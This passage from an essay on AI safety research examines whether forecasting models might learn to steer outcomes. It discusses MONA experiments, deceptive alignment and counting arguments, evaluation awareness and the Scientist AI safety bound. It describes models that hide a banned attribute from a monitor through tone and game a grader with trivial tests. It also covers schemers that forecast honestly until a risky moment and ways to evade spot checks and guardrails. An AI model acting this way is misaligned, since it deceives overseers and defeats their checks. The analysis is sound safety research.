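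They also produced farsighted behaviour without any selection among learners, using Q-learning, which estimates the average reward for each action. The learner usually repeats its last move, so cooperation usually follows cooperation and gets credit for a reward that the previous move earned. Ten of 30 learners came to cooperate most of the time. This required giving the learner an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and starting it as if it had just cooperated. Without that, it always learned to defect. A supposedly myopic method can therefore assign credit wrongly, though in this case only under favourable conditions.

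Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so the later benefit of any sacrifice goes to another learner. In both tests, context swapping reduced farsighted behaviour to near the level seen without population-based training, although learners in populations of ten still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time when selection happened every round.

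Context swapping failed in a more complicated simulation of a news service. A small network predicted which type of article each user would click and put an article in the top position. Seeing an article increased a user's interest in that type, and users who liked what they saw became more likely to return. Krueger and colleagues compared 20 learners trained normally with 20 trained with copying, and repeated the comparison 20 times. Copying the most accurate learners improved accuracy faster, but it also changed the users and their interests faster. Among learners with less than 60 percent accuracy, however, copying led to smaller changes. Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the changes, probably because the copies of the service had drifted apart and the same predictions were no longer right for all of them.

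The news simulation resembles the checkpoint example, since its only selection step was to copy the most accurate learners. Krueger and colleagues built the possibility of influence into all their environments, so the results do not show how often it would arise in practice. The results also do not depend on the predictor learning a goal. The predictor in the first test has only two adjustable numbers, and selection still pushed one of them to a value that made the next round easier.

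### Removing reward across steps in language models

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, studied strategies that need several steps to succeed, using language models as well as a small simulated world. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its immediate reward and all the rewards that follow in the same episode. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), credits it only with

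r_I + r_A

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this judgment without seeing what the action leads to. An agent can therefore learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways that the overseer considers useful. Farquhar and colleagues prove, in a simplified causal model, that MONA gives the agent no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval itself.

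In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only that summary. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality matched the rewarded decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow matched it only 70 percent of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and an incorrect one earned −1, so a model that ignored nationality and relied on cash flow could average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

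Models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored above 0.4, although a monitor found almost no references to nationality in their summaries. The models had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant, who should be rejected according to the data, than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, these models' scores fell sharply. Models trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

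In a programming task, the model wrote ten tests and then a program that had to pass them. An automated grader checked that the tests were correct but not that they were thorough. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write the same trivial test ten times. When it was asked to sort a list, for example, it tested only a list already in order and wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. Models trained with MONA earned less training reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

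In both tasks, the two methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether training credited the first step with the reward for the second. Farquhar and colleagues confirmed that models trained with both methods tried multi-step cheating in the programming task. The MONA models did not learn it, as one would expect from Demski and Dai's arguments.

Rewarding a strategy does not guarantee that a model will learn it. In one experiment, two agents competed in a series of auctions and could have earned more by taking turns winning at low prices. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, they tried this and their rewards rose, but they always went back to competitive bidding. Farquhar and colleagues blamed this on problems with the training setup and treated the experiment as inconclusive.

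The loan experiment also showed that the reward for influence can easily return. In one version, a fixed copy of the model read each summary and made a decision, and the score of that decision determined the summary's approval. The agent still learned only from its immediate reward, but it again began to convey nationality through tone, because the tone changed the copy's decisions. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval must not depend on an action's actual consequences. A developer who selects checkpoints by their live record makes a similar mistake, since the record includes the effects of earlier forecasts.

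Farquhar and colleagues do not claim that MONA guarantees myopic behaviour. An agent could unintentionally carry out the first part of a harmful strategy because that part also looks good in the short term, though they consider this much less dangerous than an agent deliberately searching for such a strategy. A model could also pursue a harmful strategy because of a character it acquired elsewhere in training.

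One MONA experiment tested whether the method could remove an existing habit. In a simulated grid, an agent earns a reward for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects the box going in. The agent can earn the reward twice by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both boxes in. The researchers started with an agent that always did this, and MONA trained it to push in only one box. But the approval in this experiment came from an ideal agent's estimate of how well each position would turn out, so training directly favoured the intended behaviour. Holdout training provides no such judgment about how a published forecast will affect later questions.

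## Whether the goal of predicting is simple enough to be the one learned

When two predictors give the same withheld forecasts, the labels fit both equally well, so which one training produces depends on which is easier for it to find. Hubinger and colleagues argue in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that this favours honest predictors, because predicting is a much simpler goal than most others developers might want a machine to have.

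### Forecasting well as a means to another goal

A deceptively aligned system has a goal its developers did not intend, and it performs well in training because doing so serves that goal. Usually, performing well protects the goal, because training modifies a system that performs badly, and the modified system might no longer pursue it. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines two narrower terms. A "training-gamer" understands how it is being trained and optimizes for the score. A "schemer" does this in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. To become a schemer, a system must be able to tell that it is in training, have a goal that extends beyond the current episode, and perform well as a means to that goal.

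Suppose a predictor has a long-term goal that a banking crisis would serve. It gains nothing by distorting a withheld forecast, because nobody will read the forecast and the only result would be a training update that weakens whatever produced the distortion. Honest forecasts are therefore the best choice in these cases for almost any long-term goal, and the predictor could have a perfect record while still having such a goal.

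Even if the predictor can't tell which forecasts will be withheld, it can answer every question honestly until one is important enough to justify the risk of a dishonest forecast. If the developer withholds one forecast in 20, the first dishonest forecast will probably reach its readers, and if it doesn't, training makes only one small correction.

Hubinger and colleagues have the same worry about any method that occasionally checks a system's answers against the truth. Such checks work only if the system can't predict when they will happen, no single output can cause a catastrophe, and the system has no other way to do harm. Even then, the system could still give a false answer on the chance that nobody checks it. Hubinger and colleagues would rather prevent deceptive systems from arising than try to contain them.

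### The argument from simplicity

Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways in which training might produce a deceptive system. In the first, training produces the simplest system that scores well, almost regardless of the order in which the system learns things. In the second, which depends on that order, the system first acquires rough goals that merely correlate with a good score. If its understanding of what training rewards then improves faster than its goals do, the easiest way to raise the score is for the system to use that understanding to pursue the goals it already has.

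Both routes depend on the intended goal being complex. An honest system has to store that goal, or at least enough information to locate it within its model of the world. A deceptive system can work out what its trainers reward whenever it needs to, so it stores only its own goal, which can be very short. Human preferences are complex, so an honest system meant to satisfy them has to store much more than a deceptive one.

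A goal's simplicity here depends on how much must be added to specify it once the system has a good model of the world. Any accurate forecaster needs to know about banks, depositors and regulators, so this knowledge gives no advantage to either an honest predictor or a system with long-term goals. An honest predictor then needs little more than an instruction to report what its model expects. Hubinger and colleagues consider this instruction almost trivial to encode, and about as simple as the simplest long-term goals. They conclude that predictive models present the easiest inner alignment problem they know of.

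How reassuring this is depends on what "about as simple" means. In one common mathematical model of simplicity, even a small difference in description length could matter a great deal, because each additional bit halves a hypothesis's starting probability. An honest goal 10 bits longer than a deceptive one would start at odds of 1 to 1,024, and one 50 bits longer at about 1 to a quadrillion.

Carlsmith expects the difference in simplicity between goals to be small and doubts that it matters much. He sees little reason why a system that has already learned two concepts should need many more parameters to aim at the complicated one than at the simple one. If a model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, an efficient code can identify any one of them with about 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, that is about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a model with a trillion parameters. He also doubts that predicting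 the next word is much simpler as a goal than getting a high reward. If he is right, simplicity gives prediction no special advantage over other intended goals and gives deceptive goals little advantage over prediction.

Carlsmith adds that training can overcome very long odds. If each gradient step at least halves the set of remaining goals, 100 steps can make up for a starting ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, and a large training run might have more than a million steps. But a step can rule out a deceptive goal only if that goal affects the score. On withheld forecasts, any difference in score would have to come from the extra work of being deceptive, such as reasoning about when to cooperate and looking for opportunities to defect. He guesses that the disadvantage of this extra work substantially outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal, and that developers could increase it by putting models under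 time pressure.

### Cameras and general inductors

Hubinger and colleagues complicate their own argument by noting that a predictor has to represent both the world and its "camera", the process that turns events into training data. For a forecaster, the camera might be a clerk who checks whether a bank has failed and records a 1 or a 0. The predictor's rule for this process also has to cover situations that never arose in training, such as two records that disagree or a world with nobody left to keep records.

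The simplest prediction rule is probably to consider every possible source of the data and give more weight to those that fit it well. Hubinger and colleagues call a system that does this a general inductor. The possible sources include ordinary records and simulations whose operators can decide what happens next. A hostile future AI might run many simulations of the predictor to influence its forecasts. Hubinger and colleagues call this problem anthropic capture, which is closely related to the "benign induction" on Wei Dai's list of dangers.

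Suppose a bank has a 10 percent chance of failing, but the predictor assigns a probability s to being in a simulation whose operators will make the bank fail. Its forecast is then 0.10 × (1 − s) + s, or 0.10 + 0.9s. If depositors will run once the published forecast reaches 12 percent, an s just above 2.2 percent is enough to cause a real run. The predictor is trying only to be accurate, but its belief that a hostile AI might be simulating it has given that AI influence over depositors.

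Withheld labels offer limited protection here. Each ordinary outcome is evidence against simulators who interfere all the time, but not against simulators who are waiting for one important question, because their simulation has so far produced the same labels as the real world.

A predictor with a fixed, physical camera would consider only recording processes that exist in the real world, so it would not forecast what a simulated record will show. Training may not produce such a predictor by default. Thinking about simulations doesn't improve a predictor's score, but Hubinger and colleagues point out that a predictor with a very general method of searching for explanations would consider them anyway. They think developers will probably need tools for inspecting a model's internal workings to be confident that they have avoided this problem.

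A physical camera also takes more information to specify, which may give deceptive predictors an advantage. A deceptive predictor doesn't need to store a rule for its training data, because it can choose whichever interpretation will gain it the most power. Hubinger and colleagues worry that "do whatever gets you the most power" might therefore be the shortest way to encode something that looks like a good camera.

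However, a deceptive predictor also needs a camera for its own goal. If that goal is to have as many paperclips as possible, it needs a way to measure how many there are in any situation, however strange. Hubinger and colleagues think the likelihood of deception will depend mainly on whether this camera or the honest predictor's is simpler. They suggest collecting training data in the most straightforward way possible, so that the honest predictor's camera is easier to specify.

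### Learning to forecast unread outcomes

With random withholding, an honest predictor has to predict what happens when nobody has read the forecast, rather than outcomes in general. This goal takes longer to describe, but it need not be much harder to learn.

A predictor with no concept of its own forecasts automatically meets the additional condition. It estimates a bank's chance of failing from the bank's reserves and recent withdrawals, without including the effect of its forecast. A predictor that has this concept must work out what would happen without its forecasts. But it already needs the concepts of a forecast and a reader to interpret the news, so the additional instruction can be short.

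Training also provides evidence for this condition. For the bank where a published forecast of 0.3 starts a panic, a predictor that includes its own effect can forecast 0.936, while one that predicts unread outcomes forecasts the true unread chance of 0.10. The average evidence for the second predictor from each withheld forecast, measured in bits, is

0.1 × log₂(0.10 / 0.936) + 0.9 × log₂(0.90 / 0.064) ≈ 3.1

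If the condition about unread forecasts makes the goal 50 bits longer, and each bit halves its starting probability, about 16 withheld forecasts provide enough evidence to offset this. If the developer withholds one forecast in 20, that takes about 320 questions about similar banks. Forecasts with little influence require many more. If publication raises the chance of failure only from 10 to 12 percent, each withheld forecast provides about 0.0026 bits of evidence, and the developer would need around 19,000 of them.

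This evidence rules out only goals that lead to different withheld forecasts:

| Goal | Withheld forecast | Average evidence against it per withheld forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Predict actual outcomes, including the forecast's own effect | 0.936 | 3.1 bits |
| Predict whatever enters the training record | 0.10 | None |
| Gain power later and forecast well in the meantime | 0.10 | None |

The additional condition is therefore a minor obstacle when the alternative goal is predicting actual outcomes. If the alternative is one of the other two goals, even a small difference in simplicity could decide which goal is learned, because no number of withheld forecasts would offset it.

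If some forecasts that were meant to be withheld leak and change their outcomes, the goal of predicting the training record will fit the labels better than the goal of predicting what happens when nobody reads the forecast. Hubinger and colleagues consider a similar problem with removing all AI-written text from a language model's training data, in the hope that the model learns never to predict such text. If any of it gets through, that rule no longer fits the data. They add that nobody yet understands how models generalize the details of how their data was collected.

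### Counting the goals that would pass

One argument for expecting deception is based on the number of goals compatible with a good training record. Only a few goals would make a system an honest predictor, but a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, such as paperclips, staples or happiness, and any of these would give it a reason to forecast well in training. If possible schemers far outnumber honest predictors, then, other things being equal, training should produce a schemer.

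Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and does not fully accept it, because it treats training as if it picked individual systems at random. Knowing that a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one doesn't tell you where Bob ate unless you know which food he prefers. He finds a "hazy" version more convincing, which holds that because so many goals could lead to scheming, the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason why training would avoid it.

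Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25 percent for a system that is somewhat more capable than humans, pursues goals coherently, understands its situation, and has been trained with standard methods on long, varied, real-world tasks. A predictor scored on one forecast at a time is quite different, and he thinks that training on shorter tasks may reduce the risk.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never learn anything general. They cite an experiment in which a network learned four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible problems, even though almost every function that fits those examples gets most of the other problems wrong. They also cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks that did almost perfectly on their training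 examples but little better than chance on new ones. The parameters of these networks were close to those of an ordinarily trained network that scored 98.5 percent on new examples. The networks that ordinary training produces are evidently not a random sample of those that fit the data. Belrose and Pope estimate the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

This is a good objection to the strict argument, but it doesn't justify such a low figure. The bad networks give wrong answers to new problems, while a deceptive predictor would forecast new withheld questions as well as an honest one. A commenter on the essay similarly argued that a predictor with any goal could scheme and give the right answers during training.

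Another commenter defended Belrose and Pope with an experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2023). An agent in a video game had learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin, because the coin was always at the right-hand end. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels fixed the problem. Withheld forecasts can similarly separate unread outcomes from actual outcomes. But they cannot separate deception from the intended goal, because a deceptive agent would collect the coin wherever the developers put it, as long as it thought it was in training.

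Belrose and Pope also question whether a network has goals that one could count. They think it learns many habits that different contexts trigger, and that people attribute a goal to it when doing so describes its behaviour compactly. They imagine a hospital system that generates surgical plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. Even with a vast number of plans to choose from, they think the system would probably pick one that exploits an error in the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room constantly and never operating. They would not expect it to blackmail the hospital's managers.

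If they are right about goals, deceptive alignment is less likely, because it requires a system to have a stable long-term goal that it pursues in new situations. Other kinds of steering do not require such a goal, including the kind that selection produced in Krueger and colleagues' very small learners.

The blog post *counting arguments in ai safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to explain why such disputes are hard to settle by counting. In the paradox, the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle depends on how the chord is chosen. The probability is 1/3 if you choose the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if you choose a point along a radius, and 1/4 if you choose the chord's midpoint.

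For predictors, the result also depends on what you count. If you count possible goals, schemers vastly outnumber honest predictors. If you instead count the five kinds of internal structure that Hubinger and colleagues consider plausible for highly capable language models, only one is deceptive by definition, though they say that a predictor maximizing its long-run accuracy could be deceptive too. The post's author accepts that counting provides some evidence, but says the evidence is weaker the further the count is from how training works.

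### What networks find simple

Research on the functions that networks tend to learn is more directly relevant. Carlsmith cites work by Mingard, who reports that untrained networks with random parameters are more likely to compute simple functions than complicated ones. Belrose and Pope add that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change. They also say that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which they think would make the chains of reasoning that scheming involves hard to implement.

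These findings concern the simplicity of a function from questions to forecasts, while Hubinger and colleagues are concerned with the length of a goal. The two can favour different predictors. A deceptive predictor applies the same rule as an honest one except when it would benefit from a different answer. These exceptions make its function more complicated, even if its goal is shorter. If training favours simple functions, it favours the honest predictor.

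This advantage is largest for a predictor that suddenly changes its behaviour, which is the case Belrose and Pope have in mind. It is smaller for a predictor that shifts a few forecasts by 0.02, because that predictor computes almost the same function as an honest one. The point about shallow networks is also weaker for a language model that writes out many steps of reasoning before giving a forecast.

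Carlsmith raises another difficulty for arguments based on simple goals. If training strongly favoured the simplest long-term goal, it might produce a system with the goal of maximizing hydrogen, even if hydrogen had no importance in training. He finds this implausible. Goals related to the training task may be easier to learn, but that would also favour an honest predictor, because accuracy is central to its training. And if training keeps replacing a system's goal with simpler ones, the system has less reason to feign cooperation, since doing so would not preserve its current goal.

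### How much current models know about their situation

Deceptive alignment requires situational awareness, which *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes as a model's ability to understand its own nature and context. Until a system has it, training penalizes any unintended goal that leads to worse performance. Hubinger and colleagues expected that models trained only to predict text might stay in this safer period for a long time, because situational awareness helps little with that task. They did not expect the period to last forever, since understanding how AI laboratories work, for example, eventually helps a model predict what people write about those laboratories.

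Researchers have mostly studied one part of situational awareness, the ability to recognize a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 language models could tell 413 transcripts of evaluations from 333 transcripts of ordinary use. Its main measure is the probability that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from ordinary use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's earlier ones.

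Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what the models would notice without being asked, if the models answer honestly. Nobody has tested that assumption. The scores also depend on where the transcripts came from. When six models rated one another's ordinary conversations, differences between the models that wrote them accounted for 11 percent of the variation in how test-like the conversations seemed.

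Models also say, unprompted, that they might be in a test. Li and colleagues cite Apollo Research's finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about evaluations in up to a third of its runs in scheming tests. Anthropic reported that the rate of such remarks rose from 20 to 80 percent over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model talked about being evaluated so often that the results would have been unreliable.

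It is less clear how much this awareness affects behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues in which adding or removing reasoning about being evaluated changed how often models took covert actions. But it cites Knecht and colleagues (2026) too, who found at most small effects on the answers of openly available reasoning models.

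A developer who builds a predictor from a current language model should therefore assume that it has some situational awareness before holdout training begins. The model may recognize an evaluation by features such as artificial wording or an unlikely scenario. But if the developer uses a random draw after every forecast to decide whether to withhold it, nothing in the question can reveal the result.

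She can check this with the same kind of measurement, by giving a capable model the information that the predictor had for each question and asking it to guess which forecasts she withheld. A score reliably above 0.5 on a large sample would show that this information helps reveal the result of the draw. A score near 0.5 would be good evidence that the predictor can't save its dishonest answers for forecasts that people will read. The predictor could still recognize an unusually important question and take the one-in-20 risk that its answer will be withheld.

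## The Scientist AI argument that unrewarded influence-seeking is improbable

Clean labels cannot show whether a predictor has a goal that steering would serve, and researchers disagree about how often training would produce one. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues try to put an upper limit on that probability for Scientist AI, a design for a predictor with no goals of its own. Bengio's team proposed the design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), and his nonprofit, LawZero, is developing it. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) outlines the reasoning. A network with random parameters has no coherent goals, and neither does the ideal reasoner that training makes it resemble. The difficulty is making sure that the network doesn't acquire any goals during training.

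### Training towards a fixed posterior

Holdout training scores a forecast against what happened. Scientist AI has a different target, a Bayesian posterior, which is the set of probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach by starting from general assumptions and taking account of all the evidence. The evidence is a dataset D that the developers fix for the whole training run. The assumptions form a prior P₀, which covers a vast range of causal models of the world and favours those with short descriptions. For a question y in context x, the target is

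P_D(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D)

The predictor's loss is zero only if it gives this probability for every question. Nobody can compute these probabilities for a model of the whole world, so training has to approach them indirectly, by reducing inconsistencies among the predictor's answers and between those answers and the data.

Ordinary text is awkward evidence for such a reasoner, because people write to persuade and are often wrong. Bengio and colleagues would therefore rewrite the data before training, in a step called contextualization. Direct measurements, proofs and the outputs of computations count as facts. Almost everything else becomes a record that somebody said something at a certain time and place. Suppose a bank's chairman says that the bank is sound. If 90 percent of banks are sound, and chairmen say so 99 percent of the time when it is true and 95 percent of the time when it is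 false, his statement raises the probability from 0.90 only to

(0.9 × 0.99) / (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.904

A predictor that took the statement as a fact would put the probability at 1.

The predictor must also consider that someone may have made a claim because it is true. This gives it practice at judging claims that nobody has verified, and lets users ask whether the bank is sound instead of what a chairman would say. Bengio and colleagues hope that contextualization will also keep the predictor from absorbing human drives, because it would learn to explain persuasive writing rather than imitate it. They specify what contextualization must achieve but give no finished algorithm for it. Because the predictor must train only on contextualized data, they start from a randomly initialized network instead of an existing language model.

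### Keeping consequences out of training

Consequence-invariant training never rewards or selects a predictor for the effects of deploying it. Bengio and colleagues apply this restriction to the objective, the update rule and the choice of checkpoint, so a developer may not keep the version whose live forecasts did best. An earlier talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025), excluded anticipated effects as well as real ones. Otherwise, training could reward a predictor for biased forecasts that it predicts will reduce its later errors, for example by influencing engineers to give it more computing power.

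The predictor still has to forecast the effects of forecasts. Bengio and colleagues treat a published forecast as an intervention, a change that someone makes to the world from outside, like a doctor's decision to give a drug. The predictor then answers the question "what is the chance that the bank fails if the newspaper publishes q?" for various values of the published figure q. No training signal passes back through that figure. Fornasiere and colleagues connect this approach to Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracles and say that getting accurate answers to such questions remains an open problem.

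Separate software, called the scaffold, chooses what to publish by rules that people can audit. Suppose the bank fails with probability 0.10, or 0.98 if a forecast of 0.3 or more is published. The predictor would give a failure probability of 0.10 if 0.10 is published and 0.98 if 0.98 is published. Both forecasts would be accurate, so the scaffold can pick the less harmful one. If the bank's initial probability of failure were 0.35 instead of 0.10, only 0.98 would be accurate once published, so no forecast would be both accurate and harmless.

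In that case a guardrail can withhold the forecast. It compares the log-odds of harm, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), with and without publication. Here the log-odds are 3.9 with publication and −0.6 without, and the guardrail withholds the forecast if the difference of 4.5 reaches the developers' threshold. But the harm estimates come from the same predictor, so one seeking to cause a bank run could get its forecast past the guardrail by giving false answers about the forecast's effects.

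### The bound on dangerous predictors

The safety theorem concerns a harmful event that the developers choose in advance, such as people losing the ability to shut the system down. A predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of that event by more than a set amount, compared with releasing no forecasts at all. Training involves chance, for example in the initial parameters and the order of the examples, so it has some probability of producing a dangerous predictor. The theorem states that at every step of training

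P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

To see what the two factors mean, imagine initializing an enormous number of networks at random and sorting them into narrow bands by their loss. R_shell is the share of dangerous predictors in the band where that share is highest. C_bad limits how much training can increase the dangerous share within any band. If one random network in a billion is dangerous at a certain loss, and one trained network in a million is dangerous at the same loss, training has enriched that band by a factor of 1,000. These figures are invented, but they show how the bound depends on both factors:

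| R_shell | C_bad | Upper limit on the chance of a dangerous predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 1 | 10⁻⁹ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10³ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁶ | 10⁻³ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁹ | 1, which rules out nothing |
| 10⁻²⁰⁰ | 10⁹ | 10⁻¹⁹¹ |

The proof is short. In each band, the dangerous share after training is at most C_bad times the initial share, and the initial share is at most R_shell. Averaging over the bands gives the bound. The theorem requires C_bad to be finite, which still allows it to be as large as a billion. Whether the bound is reassuring therefore depends on the sizes of C_bad and R_shell, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either one directly in practice.

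Testing trained predictors could not establish such small probabilities either. If a developer ran the training 1,000 times and found no dangerous predictor, she could be 95 percent confident only that the chance of a run producing one is below about 0.3 percent. Showing that the chance is below one in a million would take about three million runs without a dangerous predictor, and a reliable way to recognize one. Bengio and colleagues propose searching narrow loss bands for dangerous predictors. Such a search could refute a claim that R_shell is small but could not confirm it.

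### How many errors harm requires

The case for a small R_shell begins with the claim that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. Suppose that severely harming 100 healthy users would take 100 harmful replies to each, so the predictor would have to wrongly pass 10,000 replies. If 1% of predictors at a given loss make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. In his talk, Bengio made a similar calculation for the board game Go. If one move in 100 is good, the chance of picking 100 good moves in a row at random is 10⁻²⁰⁰.

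The chatbot figure depends almost entirely on treating the errors as independent, an assumption that Bengio and colleagues say their theorem does not make. Errors with a common cause are far more likely to occur together. If 10,000 errors are independent and each has a one-in-100 chance, the chance of making them all is one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 66,000 bits. But if a single rule, such as "pass whatever harms the user", takes 50 bits to specify in a network that already has the concepts, and each bit halves the share of networks that follow it, then about one predictor in 10¹⁵ makes all 10,000 errors. Such predictors are still very rare, but to make them common, training would have to increase their share by a factor of about 10¹⁵ instead of 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

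Some harms need only one error. One example is the failure of the bank where a published forecast of 0.3 or more starts a panic. An untrained predictor that answers 0.5 to every question will start that panic. Its estimate of the harm is 0.5 with or without publication, so the guardrail detects no increase and lets the forecast through. If most random networks begin with answers near one half, most of them are dangerous by the theorem's definition, and the bound guarantees almost nothing. Bengio and colleagues suggest that starting near one half can protect against false assurances of safety, which require a harm estimate close to zero, but this doesn't help when the guardrail compares two estimates.

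They exclude cases like this one by limiting the argument to harms that are hard to reach by chance. But their description of those harms covers very large errors as well as numerous ones. Suppose the predictor screens the actions of another AI, which proposes to run a program that would disable that AI's monitoring. The honest estimate of harm is 0.9, and the predictor answers 0.001. If training spreads 1 percent of its weight evenly over a million safety questions, and the loss is the squared distance from the honest answer, this error adds about 8 × 10⁻⁹ to the loss. Few random networks would be badly wrong on this question and accurate everywhere else, but a predictor waiting for a decisive opportunity would be. How rare the error is therefore depends on how rare such predictors are, and we cannot determine that by counting errors.

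### Rarity among predictors with the same loss

A random network can neither carry out a complicated plan nor forecast well. Accurate predictors are extremely rare among random networks, but training still finds them, so the useful comparison is between networks with the same loss. When the loss is low, those networks all encode a good deal of information about people and their plans. Bengio and colleagues define R_shell within bands for this reason.

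They support the claim of rarity with a geometric argument. Picture a predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each question. Predictors in the same band have arrows of roughly equal length, and the danger depends on how much of the arrow lies in a few critical dimensions. In a simplified case where all directions are equally likely, the critical dimensions contain on average a share b = m/d of the squared length, where m of the d dimensions are critical. The chance that this share reaches some higher level v is at most

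exp(−(d/2) × [v ln(v/b) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − b))])

Suppose there are 10,000 dimensions, and a predictor is dangerous if at least 5 percent of its squared error lies in the critical ones.

| Critical dimensions | Average share of squared error | Chance of reaching 5 percent, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 10⁻⁸⁹ |
| 200 | 2% | 10⁻³⁵ |
| 400 | 4% | 1 in 400 |

The result is extremely sensitive to how much error normally falls in the critical dimensions. Real networks err more in some directions than in others, and errors that the loss barely penalizes can be much more common than the rest. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their argument could fail if harmful errors are of this kind. Small distortions of published forecasts may well fit that description. If the bank's depositors would run at a published forecast of 0.12 instead of 0.3, raising the forecast from 0.10 to 0.12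 would start the run and add only 0.0004 to the Brier penalty. As a partial remedy, Bengio and colleagues require training to give appreciable weight to questions about harm.

R_shell also depends on where training starts. If a developer starts from a trained language model instead of random networks, and that model already tends to persuade people or protect itself, most of its initial variants may share the tendency. The theorem would still hold, but the argument about random networks would give no reason to think R_shell is small.

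### Whether training could favour dangerous predictors

Even if dangerous predictors are rare at every level of loss, gradient descent might still reach them disproportionately often. Bengio and colleagues argue that C_bad should be small because no training signal points towards them. Any concentration would have to come from an accidental correlation between being dangerous and something that affects the updates, such as gradient size or the curvature of the loss.

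They allow for considerable accidental enrichment, but expect its logarithm to grow at most in proportion to the number of coordinated errors that the harm requires. They assume this number is much smaller than the number of possible questions. For 100 errors, the enrichment could still be a factor of e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. That would more than offset an R_shell of 10⁻⁹ but not one of 10⁻⁸⁹.

Bengio and colleagues use symmetry to make the absence of a signal precise. Suppose two possible futures are equally likely under the prior, and nothing in the past distinguishes them. Training should then treat a predictor and its mirror image, with the two futures swapped, in the same way. In their example, a number moves one step left or right at a time. If the published probability of a step to the right is between 1/4 and 3/4, it becomes the true probability, so every forecast in that range is self-fulfilling.

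To steer the number towards 10, a predictor would publish 0.75 whenever the number was below 10 and 0.25 whenever it was above. But the situation is symmetrical about zero, so a predictor that follows this symmetry and publishes 0.75 at 5 must publish 0.25 at −5, which pushes the number away from 10. It therefore cannot steer towards 10 from every position, though it can still steer towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image.

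Predictors with ordinary, lopsided errors violate this symmetry, so Bengio and colleagues require it only of the training process and its objective. But a symmetrical process can produce a lopsided result, just as a pencil balanced on its point has no preferred direction but still falls in one. Training could satisfy the requirement by producing predictors that steer towards 10 and predictors that steer towards −10 equally often. The requirement prevents training from favouring one goal over its mirror images, but training could still favour predictors with some goal over predictors with none.

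Symmetry among goals protects against a harm that only one in 1,000 interchangeable goals would lead to, but it gives little protection against a harm that most of them would lead to. Bengio and colleagues cite arguments that self-preservation and power-seeking are useful for almost any goal, and their examples of harmful events include escape from human oversight. If half of all training runs produced a predictor with a long-term goal, and escaping oversight served nearly all of those goals, then close to half of all runs would produce a predictor with a reason to escape, however evenly the goals were distributed.

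A bias towards simple goal-directed systems could have this effect. If random networks of the chosen design already tend to contain such systems, the bias raises R_shell. If gradient descent finds them more readily than their initial share would suggest, it raises C_bad. Suppose that training favours shorter descriptions by a factor of two per bit, and that a goal-directed predictor's description is 20 bits shorter than that of an honest one with the same loss. C_bad is then about a million, and an R_shell of 10⁻⁹ gives a bound of one in 1,000. Such a bias would not break the rule against using the consequences of deployment, because it would reward brevity rather than effects. The debate over simplicity has not settled whether this bias exists, and the theorem does not settle it either.

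Bengio and colleagues, however, suggest looking for evidence by comparing predictors with the same loss, some of them standing in for dangerous ones, and testing whether gradients, curvature or the optimizer's state differ between the two groups. If they differ strongly, those differences could make training more likely to produce a dangerous predictor.

### Replies on inner optimizers and hidden knowledge

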